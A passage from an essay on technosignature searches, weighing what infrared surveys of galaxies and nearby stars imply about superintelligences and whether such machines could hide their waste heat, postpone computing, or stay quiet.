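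The galaxy M77 shows how an active nucleus can be mistaken for a swarm. One version of the model fits the galaxy's infrared light with a dusty nucleus, which other observations confirm is there. Another version fits it equally well with almost no light from the nucleus and a swarm at about 480 K that catches 18 per cent of the starlight. When Wright and colleagues excluded the centre of the galaxy, the estimate for the swarm fell to 10 per cent, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. If a swarm were spread through the galaxy, its signal should have remained in the outer parts.

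Another proposed test uses light from hydrogen gas. Dust makes this light redder, so an infrared excess caused by dust should come with strong reddening. Large panels around stars would produce the excess without reddening the hydrogen light.

Lacki pointed out in 2019 that most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, while dim stars are much more numerous and live much longer. Machines that needed a lasting power supply might use the dim ones. They could surround most of a galaxy's stars and still catch only a small share of its light, so a limit on captured starlight would not rule them out, although the change in the galaxy's colours might be detectable.

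Wright and colleagues also imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, using the same method on the region around the Sun. One measurement would cover about a thousand stars that together give off as much light as 500 Suns. The astronomer could detect waste heat only if it equalled the output of at least 15 to 100 Suns, so a complete swarm around the Sun alone would be too faint. Humanity's solar panels in space collect enough power to give off about 40 megawatts of heat, and the starlight in that measurement is about 10²² times greater.

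About 10 million galaxies have suitable archival data, and Wright and colleagues plan to analyse them with a faster program. Finding nothing in that many galaxies would lower the upper limits enormously. But when the test relies only on the wide surveys that cover most of the sky, it is three to four times less sensitive for elliptical galaxies, and even very rare natural oddities would produce many false candidates.

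### The search for cold heat

These searches would mostly miss machines much colder than 100 K. Garrett argues that astronomers may already have the data to look for these colder machines. Several surveys have measured nearby stars at far-infrared and submillimetre wavelengths to study debris discs. DEBRIS observed 446 stars and DUNES observed 133, both with the *Herschel* satellite. SONS observed 100 with a telescope in Hawaii.

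His detection threshold of 7 × 10¹⁹ watts is for a halo at about 15 K, 33 light-years (10 parsecs) away, in a typical survey at 850 micrometres. That is 3.5 million times humanity's power use but only a five-millionth of the Sun's output. By his table of predicted brightnesses, a halo at 30 K would need about six times as much power to be detected. For Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, the threshold would be about 7 × 10¹⁷ watts, still 35,000 times humanity's use.

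Nobody had analysed the surveys for this purpose when Garrett wrote, so he claims only that they could test for haloes at these levels, not that they exclude them. The observations were not designed to find haloes, and the existing analysis might have missed some. Around a Sun-like star 33 light-years away, a halo could extend from 10 to 300 arcseconds from the star, and software that looks for compact sources can treat such a broad, faint glow as background. The SONS survey also favoured stars with known or suspected discs, so it is not a fair sample of nearby stars.

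Complete cold shells should be easier to find. A 10 K shell with the Sun's luminosity would be bright enough to appear in the *Planck* satellite's catalogue from about 8,000 light-years away. Garrett thinks any such shells may already be in the catalogue but misidentified, since it contains many cold clouds of gas and dust.

He proposes several ways to tell a radiator from dust.

- **Spectrum.** Small dust grains emit poorly at long wavelengths, whereas a large panel emits about equally well at all of them. At long enough wavelengths, doubling the frequency makes a panel four times as bright but makes interstellar dust 11 to 16 times as bright.
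- **Temperature.** Panels that run at the temperature of their surroundings should get steadily colder over a wide range of distances from the star. A debris disc follows a similar rule but is usually confined to a narrow belt.
- **Gas and reflected light.** Natural cold clouds contain carbon monoxide, which emits at known wavelengths, and dust discs often reflect starlight. A halo of dark panels would do neither.
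- **Surroundings.** Cold clouds cluster in star-forming regions and along the plane of the Milky Way, while a shell could be anywhere.
- **Shape.** Sharp images can distinguish a broad halo from the compact centre of a distant galaxy.
- **Motion.** A halo moves across the sky with its star, but a background galaxy stays still.

The motion test would have been particularly helpful for the Hephaistos candidates. Star D moves about 0.04 arcseconds a year, or one arcsecond in 25 years, while the galaxy behind it stays where it is. No single test rules out every natural source. Debris discs, for example, also move with their stars, and their large grains emit more like panels than interstellar dust does.

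### What a null result supports

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, argues that a search that finds nothing can be evidence of absence only if astronomers have looked in the places and for the kinds of signal that matter. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find its target if the target existed.

Suppose astronomers start by giving a 50 per cent chance that one Sun-like star in a thousand has a machine that catches 10 per cent of its light and runs at 300 K, and a 50 per cent chance that none do. Such a machine would make its star 60 times as bright at 12 micrometres. The astronomers measure 10,000 Sun-like stars at that wavelength and find no excess brightness. If one star in a thousand had a machine, and the search had a 90 per cent chance of recognising each one, it should have found about nine. The chance of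 finding none would be e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. If there were no machines, the search would certainly have found none, so the probability that one star in a thousand has a machine falls from 50 per cent to about 0.012 per cent.

Now suppose the question is whether one star in a thousand has a one-gigawatt machine. The machine's heat would raise the star's brightness at 12 micrometres by less than two parts in 10¹⁵. The 10,000 measurements were very strong evidence in the previous case, but here the astronomers would have found nothing whether or not the machines existed, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

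| Machine at 300 K | Power (W) | Share of the Sun's light | Added brightness at 12 micrometres, as a multiple of the star's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt site | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Humanity's present power use | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Small swarm | 3.8 × 10²² | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Larger swarm | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 6 |
| Swarm in the example | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 59 |

To detect the one-gigawatt site, astronomers would have to measure and predict starlight about 10¹⁴ times more accurately than assumed earlier. For cases between the extremes, the strength of the evidence depends on how often dust produces a similar excess. An excess of 6 per cent could easily come from an error in the model of the star, and a sixfold excess could come from a debris disc.

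Even for large machines, a null result limits only how common they are. If the search of 10,000 stars could detect every swarm, the 3/N rule would still allow 3 stars in 10,000 to have one, or 30 million in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. In Crawford's example, technology is widespread over history but rare at any moment. If one technological species or machine arose in the galaxy each year and lasted 1,000 years, about 1,000 would exist now, or one for every 100 million stars. A perfect search of 5 million stars would then have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding one.

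The results for galaxies bear more directly on lasting expansion. Wright and colleagues expect almost every galaxy to be either untouched or fully settled, because even slow settlers could cross a galaxy in a small part of its lifetime. The searches have found no galaxy that is clearly settled by a civilization using a large share of its starlight. It is therefore unlikely that superintelligences often arise, spread through their galaxies and stay warm and active. The searches do not show which of these steps is uncommon, so superintelligences may seldom arise, or they may arise often and remain small.

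## Whether it could hide its heat or postpone its computing

Premise 6 is that a superintelligence neither hides its effects nor postpones the activity that causes them. The premise would be false if the system concealed its heat, sent the heat where nobody is looking, put off its computing, or used very little power. The physics of radiation makes heat hard to conceal or redirect. Waiting and using little power are physically easier, but whether the system would do either depends on its goals.

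### Storing the energy

According to Garrett, a structure can absorb starlight without giving it off as heat only by storing the energy or sending it away in a narrow, low-entropy beam.

Storing energy would only delay its release as heat. At one electronvolt per atom, storing the Sun's whole output would require about 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of carbon a second. A store with the mass of Earth would be full in a day and a half, and one with the mass of Jupiter in about 15 months. A structure that kept accumulating energy at this rate would break its chemical bonds and eventually overcome its own gravity.

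A machine could reduce the energy it needs by reusing energy. Lacki describes continuous recycling with no waste heat as the worst case for an observer. Only a reversible computer that never made an error or ran out of memory could achieve this, so a real machine could greatly reduce its heat but not eliminate it.

### Aiming the heat

An ideal swarm that beamed its energy away could release only a few per cent of its starlight as heat, but the beamed energy would not have done any computing. Computing turns energy into heat at the temperature of the hardware, and turning that heat back into a beam would require somewhere colder to send the entropy.

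The machine can still direct its heat. Mirrors can confine a radiator's glow to a cone, but they cannot make the glow more intense than the radiator's surface. If the cone has a half-angle θ, each square metre of its opening emits σT⁴ sin²θ instead of σT⁴, so a narrow cone needs a bigger opening or a hotter radiator. The table shows the opening or temperature needed for a flat radiator that would otherwise run at 300 K. The last column compares the average brightness with that of a source of the same power that shines equally in all directions.

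| Half-angle of cone | Share of the sky that receives the heat | Area needed at 300 K | Temperature needed with the original area (K) | Brightness inside the cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (no mirrors) | 50% | 1 | 300 | 2 times |
| 30° | 6.7% | 4 times | 420 | 15 times |
| 10° | 0.8% | 33 times | 720 | 130 times |
| 1° | 0.008% | 3,300 times | 2,300 | 13,000 times |

A Sun-powered machine could hide from most directions by radiating its waste heat into a 10-degree cone. If its radiating area stayed the same, its temperature would rise to 720 K. A machine running near the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would then lose about 60 per cent of its computing, because each erasure takes more energy at a higher temperature. Observers inside the cone would see the machine much more easily than before, so it would have to know roughly where they were to aim the cone away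 from them.

Curtis and colleagues suggest that a mind around a giant black hole could send its waste energy along the jets that some black holes produce, out of the galaxy's plane and away from most of its stars. The jets' natural flickering would help disguise the energy, so astronomers would have to look for abnormal patterns in the flicker. A faint black hole would suit a mind that wanted to hide, because less power would mean less waste energy.

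A swarm that redirects its heat still dims its star. *Dyson Spheres* notes that some astronomers have recommended searching for stars that look too faint for their distance. A swarm that caught 10 per cent of a star's light would make the star seem about 5 per cent farther away than it is.

### Choosing a wavelength that few instruments cover

A machine colder than 100 K would escape most of the searches so far, although it would be larger than a warm machine of the same power and no fainter. A single unit of it would be too faint to see from far away. Garrett calculates that a unit using 10¹² watts at 12 K, 65 light-years away, would deliver only about a hundred-thousandth of a microjansky at a wavelength of 0.87 millimetres. If observers detected the machine at all, they would detect the combined heat of all its units.

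A machine barely warmer than the 2.7 K background radiation would stand out very little in any one direction, but it would have to be enormous. At 2.8 K, it would need a surface more than five times the area of Earth's to get rid of one gigawatt of heat. Starlight also keeps objects in our part of the galaxy warmer than 2.8 K, so such a machine would have to be somewhere darker.

The opposite approach is to run the machine so hot that its glow resembles the star's light. A swarm at 3,000 K that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would brighten the Sun by at most about 6 per cent at any wavelength. At 300 K, the same swarm would make the Sun about seven times as bright at 12 micrometres. But a machine near the Landauer limit would do only about a twentieth as much computing at 3,000 K as at 300 K, and present-day electronics would fail at the higher temperature.

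Both methods depend on the limits of the observer's equipment. A machine that radiates its heat in a rarely observed band of wavelengths stays hidden only until somebody builds a good telescope for that band.

### Sending the heat into a black hole

A black hole absorbs heat and gives almost nothing back. Its gravity bends passing light inwards, so it captures light as though it were a black ball about 2.6 times its actual radius. Radiators that surrounded the hole and faced it could therefore send it heat at a rate of up to

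P = 27πr²σT⁴,

where r is the hole's radius and T the temperature of the radiators. With radiators at 300 K, a hole of ten solar masses could take about 3.4 × 10¹³ watts, nearly twice humanity's power use. The hole at the centre of our galaxy, with four million solar masses, could take about 5 × 10²⁴ watts, or 1.4 per cent of the Sun's output. Taking the whole output of a star like the Sun would require a hole of about 34 million solar masses.

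Of these methods, only dumping heat into a black hole could remove large amounts of it from view permanently. The machine would have to move to a suitable black hole, insulate its outer surface and keep gas away, because infalling gas would shine. It would also need an inconspicuous source of power, and the background radiation supplies very little.

In principle, sending waste heat into a large black hole could also reduce the energy needed for computing, because large black holes are much colder than the sky. But cold radiators shed heat slowly. At 1 K, radiators around our galaxy's central black hole could send it only about 7 × 10¹⁴ watts, and the machine would erase 27 million times fewer bits a second than at 300 K. According to *Life under a black sun*, this would work until the expansion of the universe made the sky colder than the hole.

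Lacki mentions the stranger possibility of a machine refrigerated below the temperature of the background radiation. It might send its heat into the neutrinos left over from the Big Bang, which physicists expect to be at about 1.95 K. This would take a structure that absorbs neutrinos, which ordinary matter hardly does. The machine would still be visible as a dark patch against the microwave sky.

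### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, suggests that advanced civilisations might do something similar to animals that aestivate, or sleep through the hot season. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so erasing a bit of information takes less energy later. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible might therefore gather resources early, then switch off almost everything and wait.

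The cosmic background radiation will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, a temperature set by the expansion of the universe. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. If a civilisation could turn matter entirely into energy, Earth's mass would power more computing at that temperature than the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

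A machine that postponed its computing would struggle to get the full benefit of a colder universe. Sandberg and his co-authors calculate that near the universe's minimum temperature, a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They consider about 10⁻⁸ K a more realistic temperature to wait for, because below it quantum effects cause most of the errors and further cooling does not prevent them. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, when a joule of energy will be enough to erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can now.

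Even in a cold universe, the machine should compute slowly, because its own heat keeps it warmer than the sky. With a fixed store of energy, the total number of bits it can erase is proportional to the power it uses raised to −1/4, so using energy at one ten-thousandth of the rate would allow ten times as many erasures.

The hypothesis would explain an empty sky only if:

- some civilisations matured long before humanity
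- they can expand over large regions
- they can coordinate their own members
- they can defend what they hold
- some of them choose to wait
- the waiting is almost invisible.

Waiting also makes sense only if the store is safe. On the dates given above, the amount of computing a joule can power grows by about 5 to 7 per cent every billion years. If the chance of losing the store in a billion years were higher than that, the machine should expect to do less computing by waiting. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that mature civilisations would have minimised such risks. They also point out that a mind that switched itself off would not experience the wait, though that would not help a machine whose goal had a deadline.

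### Whether waiting gains anything

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the hypothesis wrongly assumes that the entropy from an erasure must go into the background radiation. The entropy can instead go into any system that is not yet in equilibrium, such as two objects at different temperatures, and the temperature of the sky then makes no difference.

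Suppose a machine has a litre of water at 360 K and another at 280 K. It can run an engine on the flow of heat between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy from the erasures into the cooler water. The engine stops when both litres reach 320 K. By then it can have erased at most

N = (S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

bits, where S is the total entropy of the water at the start and S_max is its entropy at the end. This comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ bits, whether the machine does it now or in a trillion years.

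The water still holds all its energy, so the machine can keep the water and later run another engine between it and a colder sky. In the ideal case, each early erasure reduces the number of possible later erasures by only one, so erasing early doesn't lower the total.

Sandberg and his co-authors noted that a computer could draw on a reservoir of something other than energy to erase information, such as an ordered set of atomic spins, but they thought creating such a reservoir would take work unless nature supplied one. Bennett and colleagues replied that nature supplies vast reservoirs, because the present universe is full of things at different temperatures.

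They agree that waiting would pay after a civilisation had used up all these differences. Suppose everything it owned was at one temperature T_R, with a total heat capacity C (the energy needed to warm it by one kelvin). The maximum number of bits it could erase by letting heat flow to a sky at temperature T would then be

N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

For a store at 300 K, waiting for the sky to cool from 2.7 to 0.27 K would raise this number about tenfold. But the civilisation would first have to control all the matter within its reach and stop it from wasting energy. The stars around us still shine into empty space, so no civilisation has done this in our part of the universe.

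Even at that stage, a civilisation could delay the need to wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in insulated containers. As the sky outside cooled, the temperature difference would allow more erasures. The containers could be built from any matter, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling used to argue for lying dormant is instead another reason to expand and take control of as much of the universe as possible.

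Their criticism does not show that an active civilisation would be visible. To keep its later bonus, a civilisation would have to put its entropy into stores it controlled, because letting heat escape into the sky would lose the bonus. It could therefore compute now and give off little heat until those stores were full.

Both sides use a very simple model of the far future. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model treats the background as an unlimited sink for heat, and that a finite number of photons could undermine both arguments. A tiny photon mass could also undermine them, and experiments still allow a mass 10¹⁷ times larger than the one that would matter near the minimum temperature. Sandberg told them that their summary of the original argument was fair. When Garrett outlined the dispute in 2026, he cited the criticism but no answer to it. For now, the factor of 10³⁰ is a poor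 reason to expect a superintelligence to be dormant today.

### What a waiting machine would have to guard

A dormant machine could lose its resources to rivals, accidents or its own disobedient parts. Garrett notes that it would still need equipment for monitoring, maintenance and computing while dormant. Sandberg and his co-authors expect automatic guards that would prevent any part of the civilisation from starting early and stop newcomers from wasting resources, for example by banning self-copying probes. The guards could survive for a very long time if they kept adding backups, even slowly.

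Such guards could be hard to notice. If there were one at each of 100 billion stars, each using 10 kilowatts, they would use 10¹⁵ watts in total, compared with the about 2 × 10³⁷ watts given off by the stars of the Milky Way.

Preventing natural losses could be much more visible. A star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its life. A machine that could convert any matter entirely into energy could ignore this loss, but one that relied on nuclear fusion would lose its best fuel as the stars burned. The fusion-powered machine would have good reason to dismantle the stars or surround them with collectors, which astronomers could detect.

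About 2.5 per cent of the matter that forms stars currently ends up in black holes, where it is harder to use. A civilisation could reduce this loss by adding dust to gas clouds so that they broke up before forming very massive stars, but its galaxy would then have fewer bright blue-white stars than expected.

Collisions between galaxies throw matter into deep space. Moving a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would take an average of about 2 × 10⁴¹ watts, some 10,000 times the Milky Way's light output. Astronomers have seen no engineering on this scale. Sandberg and his co-authors conclude that any dormant civilisations near us either have little interest in matter beyond their own galaxy or supercluster, or have spread widely without caring whether their parts stay in contact.

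### Moving to the edge of the galaxy

A civilisation could also compute now but in a colder place. In 2006, Ćirković and Bradbury proposed in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that advanced civilisations would migrate towards the outskirts of the galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm a computer. Far enough out, an object's temperature falls as one over the square root of its distance from the galaxy's centre. The number of bits a computer can erase per joule therefore rises as the square root of that distance, until the background radiation keeps the computer from getting any colder.

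The benefit of moving to intergalactic space seems too small to justify the journey. Their figures for starlight imply a temperature of about 3.5 K for a large dark object between the stars near the Sun, and Garrett gives 3.5 to 4 K. Moving the object to intergalactic space, at 2.7 K, would reduce the energy per erasure by only 22 to 32 per cent. Nearly all the gain comes from moving away from a star, since moving from Earth's distance to 550 au within the solar system would already reduce the energy per erasure by about 96 per cent.

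Ćirković and Bradbury's other reasons for migrating outward may be better. Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts pose much less danger more than about 50,000 light-years from the centre of the galaxy, roughly twice as far out as the Sun. Stars in the outskirts have also turned less of the hydrogen into heavier elements. A civilisation could fuse this hydrogen itself and waste less of the energy than a star would. But the supply of matter shrinks with distance, so migration must stop somewhere.

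They expect these civilisations to be compact, more like city-states than empires, because scattering parts of a mind over the galaxy would slow its thinking. They also doubt that preventing exploding stars and similar disasters across the galaxy would ever be worth the effort. Most searches would miss a compact civilisation on the galaxy's outskirts, but mainly because of its compactness, since the same machine would be almost as hard to detect near the Sun.

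### A computer that looks like a dead planet

A superintelligence that used little enough power might fit inside a cold object in the outer part of a planetary system and look to an astronomer like lifeless rock. A dark ball the size of Pluto, 40 au from the Sun, absorbs about 3.8 × 10¹² watts of sunlight and settles at 44 K. A one-gigawatt computer inside it, running on nuclear fuel, would warm the surface by about 0.003 K. If the computer used as much power as humanity does, the surface would reach about 70 K, and an observer within the planetary system could easily notice the extra heat.

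A solar-powered computer could avoid even the small rise in temperature. If its panels were as dark as the rock they covered, they would absorb the same sunlight and eventually release the same heat. The computer could use up to about a fifth of humanity's power without changing the surface temperature. An observer might still notice the panels' unusual spectrum or signals going to and from the object.

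A machine like this with an attainable goal could be far more capable than humanity and still look like a dead planet from outside. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin chip, one gigawatt provides about 3 × 10²² 4-bit operations a second, or about 28 million human brains at Carlsmith's middle estimate. At the Landauer limit and 44 K, the same power could erase 2.4 × 10³⁰ bits a second, enough to imitate more than two trillion brains even if each brain operation required erasing a thousand bits.

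*Decolonizing technosignatures* (Neilson, 2026) gives an ethical reason for using little energy. Neilson, an astronomer of Mi'kmaw and settler descent, argues that technosignature searches mostly look for pollution, and so for societies that resemble the colonial ones on Earth. In many Indigenous traditions, animals, water and air are kin with rights of their own. A society with similar values might build technology that supports its surroundings and leaves little to detect, or that strengthens natural signs of life. This is a fair criticism of what searches assume, but a large power supply would be no easier to hide. Such a society would be inconspicuous mainly because it chose not to build on a large scale.

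### Turning inward, or spreading quietly

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, as Ivliev summarises it, is that advanced civilisations move towards dense, efficient computing instead of colonising space. A dense machine could radiate only a little heat because its surface would be small. A solid ball one kilometre in radius radiates about 6 gigawatts at 300 K and 700 gigawatts at 1,000 K, however much hardware it contains. Neither would be visible from another star.

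Ivliev accepts that a civilisation might do most of its computing at home, but he thinks it would also send out backups. He considers a backup worthwhile if

pV > c,

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything at home, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost of the backup. Since small probes are cheap, he argues that a tiny p is enough. A civilisation would refuse only if it always valued more computing at home above any backup.

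The formula omits the harm that a backup could do by becoming a rival or revealing where its makers live. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a disaster at home, and a 2 per cent chance that a backup would become a rival and destroy the original, sending the backup could be a mistake even if it were free.

Ivliev's overall proposal, which he calls the "quiet expansion filter", is that civilisations would spread through small machines that hibernate for long periods and seldom communicate. These machines would use little power because their tasks, such as keeping archives and observing planets, need little. He therefore recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits in the solar system for small, inactive objects.

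His reasons for expecting expansion also cast doubt on the idea that it would be quiet. He argues that civilisations have different values, so at least a few would send probes even if most refused. By the same reasoning, at least a few would expand conspicuously.

### Whether everyone would have to stay quiet

The "monocultural fallacy", which Wright and colleagues base on a 1975 argument by Michael Hart, is to forget that a motive for silence can explain why we see no civilisations only if it holds for all of them. It must also hold for every group within a civilisation, since a single group that broke away and built a swarm could make the whole civilisation visible.

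The chance that every superintelligence stays quiet falls quickly as the number deciding independently grows. If each has a 99 per cent chance of staying quiet, the chance that 1,000 of them all do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

The calculation fails if the decisions are not independent. Sandberg and his co-authors point out that one dominant civilisation could enforce quiet on everyone else in its territory, perhaps to protect resources it was saving. If its territory were large enough, an observer inside would see what looked like universal agreement, even if civilisations farther away behaved differently.

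Enforcement over such distances would be hard. If a newcomer's power use doubled every year, it could grow from that of today's data centres to the Sun's whole output in 53 years. A guard that set out at nearly the speed of light when the newcomer's light reached it would have to be within about 26 light-years to arrive before then. If the newcomer's power use grew by 10 per cent a year, the limit would be about 190 light-years. The enforcer would need guards throughout its territory, and all of them would have to keep the same goal for as long as the policy lasted.

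An enforcer would also have to tolerate humanity, at least for now. Sandberg and his co-authors note that the simplest way to control young civilisations is to prevent them from arising, which has not happened here. The enforcer would instead have to limit what they could build or eventually bring them into its own system. The empty sky is not evidence for such an enforcer, because it would look the same if nobody were there. But if humanity tried to launch self-copying probes, an enforcer that banned them would have to intervene.
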